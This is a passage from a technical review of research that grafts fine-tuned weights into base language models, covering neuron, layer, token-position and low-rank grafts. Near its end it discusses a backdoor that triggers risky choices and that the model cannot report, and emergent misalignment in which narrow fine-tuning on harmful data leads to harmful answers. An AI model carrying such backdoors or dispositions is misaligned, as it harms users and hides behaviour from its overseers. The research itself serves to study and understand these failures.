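| Llama 3.2 3B | Neurons | 80% | 90,830 s | 6 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 53% | 484,704 s | 5 s |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons | 49% | 1,766,161 s | 28 s |

Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from the 13B model would share about two, so an overlap of 49% is far above chance. But about half of the neurons on the estimated list don't belong there, so a claim about any particular neuron needs an exact graft. The results for groups of neurons are more reliable because Sun and colleagues grafted the real weights, even though they used the estimate to choose most of the groups. Errors in the ranking would mostly make a chosen group less effective than the best possible one.

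### What the neuron grafts restored

On the capital-letters task, the highest-scoring components were mostly neurons in early layers, whereas activation patching gave higher scores to heads in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the 8B and 13B models. Grafting the top-ranked neurons into the 3B base model made it write in capitals or put a title in double angle brackets when asked. Grafting heads restored less of this behaviour.

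They also disabled neurons in the instruction-tuned model. Disabling a fairly small set of the early neurons made the model abruptly stop following instructions, although no single neuron accounted for much of the behaviour. Disabling later neurons had a more gradual effect, with each contributing its own share. The abrupt collapse suggests that the scoring method may miss neurons that work only in combination, because it grafts one component at a time and each of these neurons would score close to zero by itself.

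When Sun and colleagues grafted the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base models regained what they describe as a substantial portion of the tuned models' accuracy across the six tasks. In the 3B model, 5% of the neurons is about 11,500 neurons, or 106 million weights. This is about 3% of the model's weights, a much larger share than the 0.01% in the RoBERTa masks.

The neurons were partly specific to each task. For each task, Sun and colleagues grafted the 2,000 top-ranked early neurons into the base model and tested it on all six tasks. Recovery was usually strongest on the task used to choose the neurons, with weaker effects on the others. Few heads or neurons ranked near the top for several tasks. The model evidently doesn't have one set of neurons for following instructions in general.

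As with trained masks, some of this specificity comes from the selection itself, because the first-order score favours neurons whose changes happen to point along one task's direction. Sun and colleagues compared the components they chose with randomly selected ones, which tests the choice of neurons but not the changes inside them. Shuffling the delta, the control proposed above for trained masks, would be just as useful here.

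They also ranked neurons by one part of the slice at a time. Rankings from the gate column or the up column alone matched much of the full ranking, but the ranking from the down row alone matched it much less well. Neurons chosen by their gate and up columns together restored the most behaviour, and the up column alone did better than the gate column alone. So instruction tuning seems to work largely by changing when neurons fire. However, a neuron that is silent in the base model stays silent if only its down row changes. The changes to the down rows may still matter once the gate and up changes are in place.

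Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B. For each head and neuron, they gave more weight to the version with the higher score. The method had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. When it merged a coding model with an instruction-following model, the result scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. But the instruction-following model scored only 35.5% by itself, so the merge did more than preserve that model's skill. The result is therefore better evidence that the scores are useful than that they correctly locate the skill.

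### Grafting whole layers

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems, then returned the first five and last two of its 32 layers to their base values. The model kept its improvement in mathematics. This reverse graft is equivalent to grafting the changes from the rest of the model into the base model, so those changes are enough to produce the improvement.

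This is a fairly weak form of localisation, because 25 of 32 layers is 78% of them. Bandarkar and colleagues had also tried keeping only the rows of the weight matrices that changed most, but needed more than 70% to 80% of the parameters to preserve the gain. Choosing by layer therefore let them discard about as much of the update as choosing by size of change.

Choosing by layer had the advantage of leaving the outer layers free for a language delta. Bandarkar and colleagues had fine-tuned other copies of Llama on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, and in these copies the largest changes were to attention in the first and last few layers. They replaced the outer layers of the mathematics model with those of a language model. Apart from the embedding and output weights, which they averaged, the result is the base model with the mathematics delta grafted into the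 middle layers and the language delta into the outer ones. They also tried averaging the two models' layers at the boundary, but found no significant benefit.

The table gives average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The averages cover three fine-tunes of each kind and the nine ways of pairing them.

| Language | Base | Language fine-tune | Mathematics fine-tune | Swapped layers |
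|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The swap combined the two skills in Swahili and Telugu, but in Bengali and Japanese it did worse than the mathematics model alone. When Bandarkar and colleagues tried different numbers of layers and kept the best setting, the Bengali score rose to 38.7, but the Japanese score reached only 40.1. They point out that their Japanese fine-tunes had barely improved on the base model.

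The middle-layer changes can still work when the layers around them come from a different fine-tune. The Japanese loss is harder to interpret, since the mathematics model's original outer layers may have helped with Japanese problems, or the new outer layers may have interfered. Testing the mathematics model in Japanese with its outer layers reset to base values would help separate these explanations. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the swap works partly because they trained the two models only briefly, so the models still used similar internal representations. Longer training could make the swap fail.

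### Grafting one type of matrix

One can also graft a single kind of matrix in every layer. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. They chose the attention output projection, which holds the output weights of all heads in a layer, because it had changed more than any other attention matrix. They tested the grafts on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

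| Weights from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Attention query, key and value | 0% | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0% | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

Grafting the output projections gives a recovery of 0.8. The base model solved two problems, the grafted model six and the reasoning model seven. The gain of four problems over the base model suggests that the graft helps, but it could be partly luck.

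The MLP graft's score of zero doesn't show that the MLP changes were unimportant. The grafted model fell into repeating the same few words, which explains its very long answers, and a model in that state can't solve problems even if its weights contain useful changes. Grafting every MLP without the fine-tuned attention weights separates matrices that were trained together in every layer. Sun and colleagues grafted only a few per cent of the neurons, and Bandarkar and colleagues kept each layer whole, so neither disrupted the model as much. Grafting the MLP changes in a few layers at a time would be a more informative test.

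The output-projection result also failed to hold for the larger, 7-billion-weight versions of the two models. Shao and Wu found that the graft made answers longer but didn't notably improve results on hard mathematics. They suspected a mismatch in the layer-normalisation weights, which differ more between the larger models, but grafting those weights as well didn't help.

For still larger models, they switched from grafting to training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, changing only the output projections, the layer-normalisation weights, and the embedding and final output layers. This model matched full fine-tuning on AIME, at 36.7%, and came close on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, with 89.0% against 90.6%. It did less well on graduate-level science questions, with 52.0% against 59.1%. Leaving out the output projections lowered the AIME score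 to 20.0%. This is the same kind of evidence as BitFit's. It shows that the output projections can learn much of the skill when most other weights can't change, but the failed 7B graft is a reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill there.

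## Grafting weights at chosen token positions

The grafts described so far run the same hybrid model on every token. But a change to the weights may matter only at particular tokens. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that two actors appeared in a film together. The new weights might add this fact to the residual stream as soon as the model reads the first actor's name, or they might supply the second actor's name only when the model is about to produce it. An ordinary graft can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses the new weights at both positions.

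In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) ran models with fine-tuned weights at some token positions and base weights at the rest, a method they call dynamic weight grafting. In all four small models they tested, using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance.

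### How the swap works

The mask now has an entry for each component at each token position:

θ_c(t) = θ_base,c + m_c(t) × (θ_ft,c − θ_base,c)

Here c is a component, such as the query matrix of one layer, and t is a token position. If m_c(t) is the same at every position, this is an ordinary component graft.

A transformer normally processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel. To change weights between tokens, Nief and colleagues process the tokens one at a time. At each position, the algorithm copies in the fine-tuned version of every component whose mask entry is one, runs the token through all the layers, saves the token's keys and values, and restores the base weights.

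Keys and values are the vectors through which later tokens read earlier ones. An attention head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it reads. At position t, the head adds this to the residual stream:

out(t) = O(t) × [sum over s ≤ t of α(t, s) × v(s)]

O is the head's part of the output matrix, v(s) is the value saved at position s, and α(t, s) is the share of position t's attention that goes to position s. The query and O come from the weights in use at t, but the key and value of an earlier token come from the weights in use when the model processed that token, and the algorithm never recomputes them. If the model processes a name with fine-tuned weights, every later token attends to the fine-tuned keys and values for that name, even if the model processes the rest of the sentence with base weights.

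Base queries must then work with fine-tuned keys. Nief points out in a plain-language write-up, *Localizing Finetuned Information in Transformers*, that this could easily have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed the model's internal representations so much that the mixture produced nonsense.

### Four grafts on one sentence

*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, uses the example "Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet". Suppose the base model was never trained on this fact and the fine-tuned model has learned it. The prompt is "Zendaya co-starred with", and for simplicity each word counts as one token. The table shows which weights process each word.

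| Graft | "Zendaya" | "co-starred" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | fine-tuned | base | base |
| Last token only | base | base | fine-tuned |
| Name and last token | fine-tuned | base | fine-tuned |
| Everything else | base | fine-tuned | base |

In the name-only graft, the fine-tuned weights process "Zendaya" before the model has reached "co-starred", so their output can't depend on the rest of the prompt. They can only add information about Zendaya to the residual stream, and that information reaches later tokens through the saved keys and values. If the model then predicts "Timothée", the new fact must have entered at the name, and the base model's existing way of looking up facts about a person was enough to extract it. Nief and colleagues call this route enrichment.

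In the last-token graft, the saved keys and values for "Zendaya" contain only what the base model associates with her. The fine-tuned weights at "with" must produce the co-star's name from those associations. Nief and colleagues call this route "recall".

Grafting at both the name and the last token allows both routes. Grafting everywhere else blocks both, and is the same as a reverse graft at those two positions.

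### The test on film facts

The four models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Nief and colleagues built three datasets of 1,000 film records each. One had invented films with real actors, one invented films with invented actors, and one real films with their actors shuffled. A typical record pairs Sarah Alexander with Annette O'Toole in *The Day*, a science fiction film from 2028. They put each record into ten templates, half written like encyclopedia articles and the rest as short statements or questions with answers. This gave just under 10,000 training texts per dataset.

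They fine-tuned with AdamW. Panigrahi and colleagues didn't get a good sparse graft with this optimiser, but that is less of a problem here because a position graft copies every weight at the chosen positions, so the whole fact doesn't have to be in a few weights.

The main test prompt had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the five tokens the model rated most probable. Nief and colleagues chose top-5 accuracy because the prompt has other reasonable continuations, such as "the" or a film title, and because a name can begin with different tokens, such as "Rob" or "Robert".

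With fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token, all four models matched or nearly matched their fully fine-tuned versions in accuracy. With fine-tuned weights at all the other tokens instead, accuracy was close to zero, about the same as for the base models. The pattern was similar in all three datasets, so it didn't matter much whether the model already had information about the actors or whether the new facts contradicted old ones.

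Using fine-tuned weights only at the last token or only at the name was sometimes enough for the model to recall a fact. Gemma reached 53% with them at the last token alone, compared with 100% for the full fine-tune, and GPT2-XL reached 28% with them at the name alone. These results rule out the simple account that the update stores each fact at one step of the computation and the rest of the model only passes it along.

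The last token of the main prompt, "with", is part of the phrase that describes the relation, so the fine-tuned weights might matter there because of the word rather than because the model is about to answer. Nief and colleagues checked this with a second prompt whose last word is not part of the relation, "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named", and found similar results.

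They also tried including the film's title in the prompt. Fine-tuned weights at the title alone were not enough to produce the co-star, but they improved on the last-token graft in every model. Adding them to the name-only graft helped GPT2-XL, made little difference to Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse.

### Differences between the models

Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in Pythia and GPT2-XL, while GPT2-XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which helps recall, and that GPT2-XL's 48 layers (the others have 16 to 32) may help enrichment. But the four models also differ in training data, normalisation and how they represent word order, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

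The words between the name and the last token also matter. In every model except Gemma, using fine-tuned weights everywhere but the name worked better than using them only at the last token, and the gap was large in Pythia and GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL also did fairly well with fine-tuned weights everywhere but the last token, where the other three models scored close to zero. Nief and colleagues suspect that the model can extract the fact from the name at a word such as "starred" and pass it on to the last token, but they didn't test this.

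But fine-tuned weights at the middle words have almost no effect when both ends of the sentence use base weights. The middle words therefore seem to contribute only when the name or last token also uses fine-tuned weights.

The result also depends on how heavily the model is trained. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay, and 10,000 extra web texts and film reviews to limit forgetting. Grafting at both positions still worked best, but grafting at either one alone worked less well than in the main experiment. Some of the redundancy in the main experiment may therefore come from training heavily on a narrow set of facts.

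### Which weights do the recall

A position graft shows when the update acts on a sentence but not which weights are responsible. To narrow this down for recall, Nief and colleagues needed to separate the facts from everything else that fine-tuning teaches, such as the format of the prompts. They trained two models, a task model that learns the format and a fact model that also learns the facts. (Their own name for the fact model is the relation model.)

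The design depends on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with". The task model is trained on only one order, for example with Tom Cruise always before Josh Hartnett, while the fact model is trained on both. The test prompt is "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with". The task model has learned to answer this kind of prompt but shouldn't be able to produce "Tom Cruise".

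Nief and colleagues grafted parts of the fact model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked almost as well as grafting all the attention matrices and the MLPs. Grafting them only in the last quarter of the layers still recovered most of the performance. The MLPs alone were not enough. Leaving out the output matrices reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

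The key and value matrices had little effect, partly because of the method. When the last token reads from the name, it uses the key and value that the task model computed and saved at the name's position. Swapping the key and value matrices at the last token changes only what that token reads from itself. The small effect of the query matrices is more informative. It suggests that the task model already attends to the right place, and that the fact model differs in how it processes the information from there.

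This fits the experiment by Shao and Wu, where the output matrices alone accounted for much of a small model's skill at mathematics. It also helps explain an apparent conflict with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling MLPs did. Disabling attention stops the last token from receiving information from the name, whereas Nief and colleagues left attention working and changed only the weights that had learned the fact.

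They then built a hybrid from three models. The base model supplied most of the weights. The task model supplied attention at the name and the last token. The fact model supplied the output matrices and MLPs in the second half of the layers, but only at the last token. They varied which parts of the task model they used at the name and concluded that recall needs task-trained attention there as well as at the last token.

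Task-trained attention at the name probably helps recall but isn't strictly required. Gemma had already reached 53% without it in the earlier experiment, which used base weights at the name. That graft used every fine-tuned weight at the last token, which may have made up for the lack of task-trained attention at the name.

The task model was also trained many times on Cruise and Hartnett together, but only in the other order. Its attention weights could contain some trace of the pairing that the fact model's weights can use to answer the test prompt, even though the task model alone can't. Training the task model on entirely different actors would rule this out.

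### Wikipedia articles about new films

Template sentences are much more uniform than ordinary text. For a more realistic test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five language-model rephrasings of each article.

Using fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them only at the other tokens did no better than the base model. Each route alone recovered some of the performance, but less than with the templates, so Nief and colleagues also reported whether the right token was in the top 50 predictions.

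The test is small, and some details of these films may have been public before the model's release, so the base model could already have been trained on them. That would make fine-tuning look more effective than it was, but it wouldn't easily explain why the fine-tuned weights matter at these two positions and not elsewhere.

### Limits of the score

Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure. Nief and colleagues published the token probabilities for five randomly chosen prompts on which Gemma used fine-tuned weights only at the last token. The correct name was in the top five for four prompts but ranked first for only one. In one of the four, the model gave "John" a probability of 90.1% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which ranked fifth. A Llama graft that gave the correct "Lindsay" 2.4% was counted as wrong because five other names were slightly more probable.

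The 53% for Gemma therefore means that the right name was one of the grafted model's leading candidates about half the time, not that the model would answer half of the questions correctly. With stricter cut-offs, including one that accepts only the most probable token, the overall pattern was the same but the single routes were weaker.

Some grafted models also predict common words instead of the correct answer. In one typical case, Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the name assigned probabilities of 36.5% to "a", 15.1% to "an", 9.1% to "the" and 1.6% to the correct "Robert". Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing the weights makes the model uncertain, so it defaults to words that are frequent in any text. If so, a grafted model can score low under a strict cut-off because the two sets of weights fit together poorly, even when the fact is present.

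Nief and colleagues also tested only facts that take one step to retrieve. A question about the birthplace of Zendaya's co-star, for example, would take two steps. Their largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and bigger models may retrieve facts differently.

The method would need some adaptation to study a disposition such as emergent misalignment. The film test scores a single next token, but misalignment appears over a whole answer, and each token in that answer is the last one until the next is generated. One could use fine-tuned weights while the model processes the question and base weights while it generates the answer, then do the reverse and compare the misalignment rates.

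## Splitting a low-rank update into ranks

There are infinitely many ways to write a LoRA adapter's delta as a sum of rank-one pieces, and the pieces behave differently in each. So if grafting one piece restores a skill, that doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the skill there.

### What one component computes

LoRA keeps a base weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product gives the delta:

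ΔW = (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer sets before training. B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, a full delta has 25 million entries, but a rank-one adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers.

Write bᵢ for column i of B and aᵢ for row i of A. Multiplying a column by a row gives a full-sized matrix, and the delta is a sum of r of these:

ΔW = (α/r) (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ)

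Each term is a rank component. When the matrix receives an input x, component i adds this to the output:

(α/r) × (aᵢ · x) × bᵢ

The dot product aᵢ · x is a single number that measures how far the input points along aᵢ. So the component responds to one direction of the input and changes the output along one direction.

A rank component is similar to a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The component also adds a fixed vector, but scales it by an amount that depends on the input and can be zero or negative. The two are most similar in the attention output and MLP down matrices, which write to the residual stream. In a query matrix, the component changes which tokens an attention head attends to.

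A graft of one component has to include the factor α/r from the original adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used α = 256 for a rank-one adapter and α = 64 for a rank-32 adapter, which gives factors of 256 and 2. Saving one component of the rank-32 adapter as a new rank-one adapter with α still at 64 would make the graft 32 times too strong. Some adapters, such as the rank-stabilised ones in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, divide α by the square root of r instead.

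### Why the trained ranks are not unique

Take any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns. Then

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and its inverse cancel. An adapter with the matrices BR and R⁻¹A therefore has the same delta as the original and gives the same outputs on every input. But its columns and rows are different, and so are its components.

For example, let α/r = 1 and let B and A both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that ΔW is the identity too. Let R have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The table shows what each component adds when the input is (1, 1).

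| Factoring | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| BR and R⁻¹A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the second row, component 1 responds to the direction (1, −1), which has a zero dot product with the input (1, 1). If a skill depends on raising the first output for this input, grafting component 1 transfers the skill with the first row's factoring but has no effect with the second row's.

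The training loss depends on B and A only through their product, so all factorings of the same product fit the training data equally well. The random starting values and the optimiser determine which factoring training produces. A successful graft of component 1 still shows that this change is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the update has a natural part called "rank 1".

The problem disappears in a rank-one adapter, where R is just a number that multiplies the column and divides the row, so the component stays the same. The sign of a · x is still arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the update unchanged.

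### Ordering components by size

For adapters of higher rank, the usual remedy is singular value decomposition (SVD), which works from ΔW alone and so gives the same result whatever the factoring:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + …

The columns uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The same is true of the rows vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are positive and in descending order. To truncate the update, a researcher keeps the top k terms and grafts their sum. No other matrix of rank k is closer to ΔW, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

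The individual components are unique if the singular values are all different. In the example above they are both 1, so SVD doesn't determine a unique pair of components. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a valid decomposition, but so do (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and with these, component 1 produces the whole output for the input (1, 1). Exact ties are unlikely in a trained adapter, but near-ties are a more practical problem because a small change to ΔW can then rotate the components substantially. Grafting the top k components together is safer, because their sum is well defined as long as there is a clear gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁.

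A large singular value also doesn't guarantee a large effect on behaviour. It is the length of the output when the input has length 1 and points along v, but real inputs may rarely point that way. Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1, and on typical text v₁ · x is 0.01 and v₂ · x is 2. The first component then adds a vector of length 0.1, and the second adds one of length 2. Later layers may also be very sensitive to one output direction and unaffected by another.

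### Truncating a full fine-tune

SVD works on any matrix, so a researcher can truncate the delta of a full fine-tune the same way, one weight matrix at a time. Biases and layer-normalisation weights are vectors and have no such decomposition, so the researcher must either copy their changes whole or leave them out.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) truncated the updates from several training methods. The table gives each graft's MATH-500 score as a percentage of the fully trained model's score, for DAPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) and four other methods. Ordinary distillation trains a model to copy a teacher model's answers, while in on-policy distillation the model writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token.

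| Components kept | DAPO | DPO | On-policy distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 100 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Top 10% | 100 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Top 50% | 100 | 88.3 | 80.3 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Top 90% | 100 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 46.8 | 23.3 |

For DAPO, one component per matrix was enough to match the trained model. The figures are ratios rather than recovery, so the middle columns overstate how well the grafts worked. DPO, on-policy distillation and supervised fine-tuning all started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which can already solve many of these problems. A DAPO run from the same model scored 62.3% after a twentieth of its training and 81.0% at the end. A graft that added nothing would probably still have a ratio well above 50%, so the 62.3% for DPO's largest component may represent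 little or no recovery. The 2.5% for supervised fine-tuning means the graft destroyed abilities the base model already had.

The likely reason is that Cai and colleagues scaled up the part they kept until it was as large as the whole update. The largest component had on average 19.3% of the update's size for DAPO and 7.7% for supervised fine-tuning, so they multiplied it by roughly 5 and 13, respectively. The supervised update was also about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update before scaling. Adding a change of that size along a single direction could easily break a model, even if the component would have been harmless at its original strength. The DAPO result shows only that the direction is sufficient when amplified about fivefold. When they varied the strength, performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full update's size, which is several times the component's original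 size.

The last row is better evidence that small components can matter. The smallest tenth of the components can contain at most a tenth of the sum of squares, so the rescaling is at most about 5%. Yet removing them lowered the supervised model's score by more than half. When Drake and Eberstadt truncated a full fine-tune on bad medical advice, misalignment also returned only gradually as they kept more components.

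A test on Kuhn poker, a simple card game, gives a cleaner estimate of recovery for reinforcement learning because the model began with almost no skill. Its win rate against a Gemini model was 3% after a twentieth of training and 65% at the end. The largest components alone gave 62%, a recovery of about 0.95.

One component may be enough because reinforcement learning often changes little of the text a model writes. When Cai and colleagues had the rank-one model write the first 20 tokens of a solution and the base model finish it, performance came close to that of the fully trained model. Much of the gain seems to come from starting the solution well, which could require only a simple change to the weights.

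Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, found a similar contrast in a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. The top 1% of components, rescaled in the same way, recovered the full gain from on-policy distillation but failed for supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. The distillation update was about 17 times smaller and more concentrated, with 29% of its sum of squares in the top 16 components of a typical matrix, against 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues recovered much less of the gain from their own on-policy distillation with the top 1%. They started from a model without reasoning training, so distillation may have had more to change.

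### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

One can also restrict training to rank one from the start, instead of truncating a finished update. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this way on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They put a rank-one adapter on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer. The resulting 448 components together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

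| Test | Base | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tune | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 0.86 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 0.90 |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so one extra problem would change recovery by 0.09. By all three tests, however, the adapters learned most of the skill.

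This is surprising because the largest component of each matrix was useless in the supervised fine-tune that Cai and colleagues truncated. The two studies used different models and data, and rescaling may have caused much of the damage in the truncated model. Even setting that aside, the results needn't conflict, because a few parameters can learn a skill that full fine-tuning spreads more widely, as with BitFit.

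Rank one makes the component in each matrix unambiguous, and its activation at each token is the single number a · x. Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each component was most active and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step, and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. About 22% of the components had one clear meaning, about the same share as the base model's MLP neurons, but the components responded to reasoning and mathematical symbols more often than the neurons did.

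When components were switched off one at a time, those in the MLPs, especially the gate matrices, had the largest effect on the model's predictions. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning works largely by changing when neurons fire. The model still did better than the base model with all the attention components off, but with all the MLP components off it did worse than the base model on one of the three tests. The attention components can therefore hurt performance without the MLP changes learned alongside them.

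A readable activation doesn't prove that a component does what its description suggests. Ward and colleagues tried using the directions as steering vectors, but they needed more than 50 times the normal strength for a noticeable effect, and at that strength the model kept writing "Wait" and backtracking. They consider the result inconclusive.

### Adapters that act as a steering vector

An adapter can also have a high nominal rank but write almost entirely in one direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this in rank-64 adapters for Gemma 3 12B. They studied cases where a model draws conclusions not stated in its training data. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios may describe itself as a risk-taker, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function may be able to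 say what the function is.

Adapting only the MLP down matrix of one well-chosen layer often worked at least as well as adapting the MLPs in every layer. For each task, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that such an adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of a task's vectors lay along the same line, though their lengths and signs could differ. If that were true for every input, ΔW would have rank one. The test covered only 40 tokens per task, so ΔW could have other components that those tokens don't activate. Still, comparing outputs on real text is more informative than looking at singular values alone, because it accounts for which input directions occur in practice.

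The researchers then extracted the shared direction and added it to the base model at a fixed strength, without the adapter. On the function task, this matched the adapter in early layers, but the results were more variable and generalised less well overall. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the adapters on every task except one that involved a backdoor. On the function task and a similar task about unnamed cities, they added the vector only at the code name that stood for the function or city, so they supplied by hand some of the dependence on input that an adapter has to learn.

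Different directions can produce the same skill. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function with five random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low similarity to each other. These vectors are different changes to the model, whereas the ambiguity of factoring comes from the different ways to split a single delta.

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers trained a single steering vector, which they added to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. With this vector, the model did the task almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that they pick up information from the trigger whenever it is present. When they restored the base model's queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped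 working. Neither the adapters nor the vectors enabled the model to report reliably that it had a backdoor.

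## Emergent misalignment in rank-one and low-rank updates

Researchers have two ways to look for emergent misalignment in small weight updates. They can train a small LoRA adapter on harmful data and check whether the model becomes broadly misaligned. If it does, an update of that size can produce the misalignment. They can also transplant part of a finished fine-tune's weight delta into the base model, which tests whether that part of the larger update carries the misalignment. Neither result implies the other. BitFit showed that a model can learn a task when only its biases are trained, but that grafting the biases from an ordinary fine-tune doesn't transfer the skill.

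### Training a rank-one adapter

Edward Turner and colleagues trained rank-one adapters in 2025. Rao and colleagues describe the set-up as a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on narrow harmful data such as risky financial advice. The adapter can only add multiples of one vector to one matrix's output, but this is enough to make the model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance.

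Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment to test how robust the effect is. They trained the model in rounds, first on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again, and regularly asked it the usual eight questions, 50 times each. Misalignment rose sharply in the first round. In the second, about 40 examples of good advice removed most of it. Surprisingly, the third round didn't bring it back. A rank-32 adapter behaved similarly.

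The cause was the length of the answers. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a new round of bad advice misaligned the model again. So a surface feature of the data unrelated to harm can determine whether an adapter picks up the disposition.

Turner and colleagues had also reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's vectors change direction as the model becomes misaligned. To look for it, Rao and colleagues computed

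cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

where vₜ is the adapter's column or row at training step t. The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back the way it came. They saw a spike near step 200 of the first round, but no such spike in later rounds, and it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment. The misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from the rank-32 runs, so it is a loose test. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the model acquires the disposition at the moment when the adapter settles on a direction.

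An adapter on a single layer can also cause emergent misalignment. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, single-layer adapters trained on insecure code caused clear misalignment when placed at layer 21 or 41, a moderate amount at layer 31, and almost none at layer 51. Rank-32 adapters generally caused more misalignment than rank-4 adapters. Layer 51 could still contribute to misalignment in an ordinary fine-tune, where earlier layers also change.

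### Training at different ranks

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate adapter ranks rather than rise steadily with rank. Under this hypothesis, a very small adapter learns too little to change the model much, while a very large one can learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. An adapter of intermediate rank fits the data most easily by strengthening a misaligned character that the model could already imitate.

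Cundy, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined, as predicted.

But the rate was only around 2%, and most of it came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, where a shortage of capacity should no longer matter. The decline could also have other causes. Models that had learned the task better answered in code more often, and the coherence filter removed more of their answers because the judge tends to rate code as incoherent. Cundy also had to store the models at 4-bit precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision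 as well as rank.

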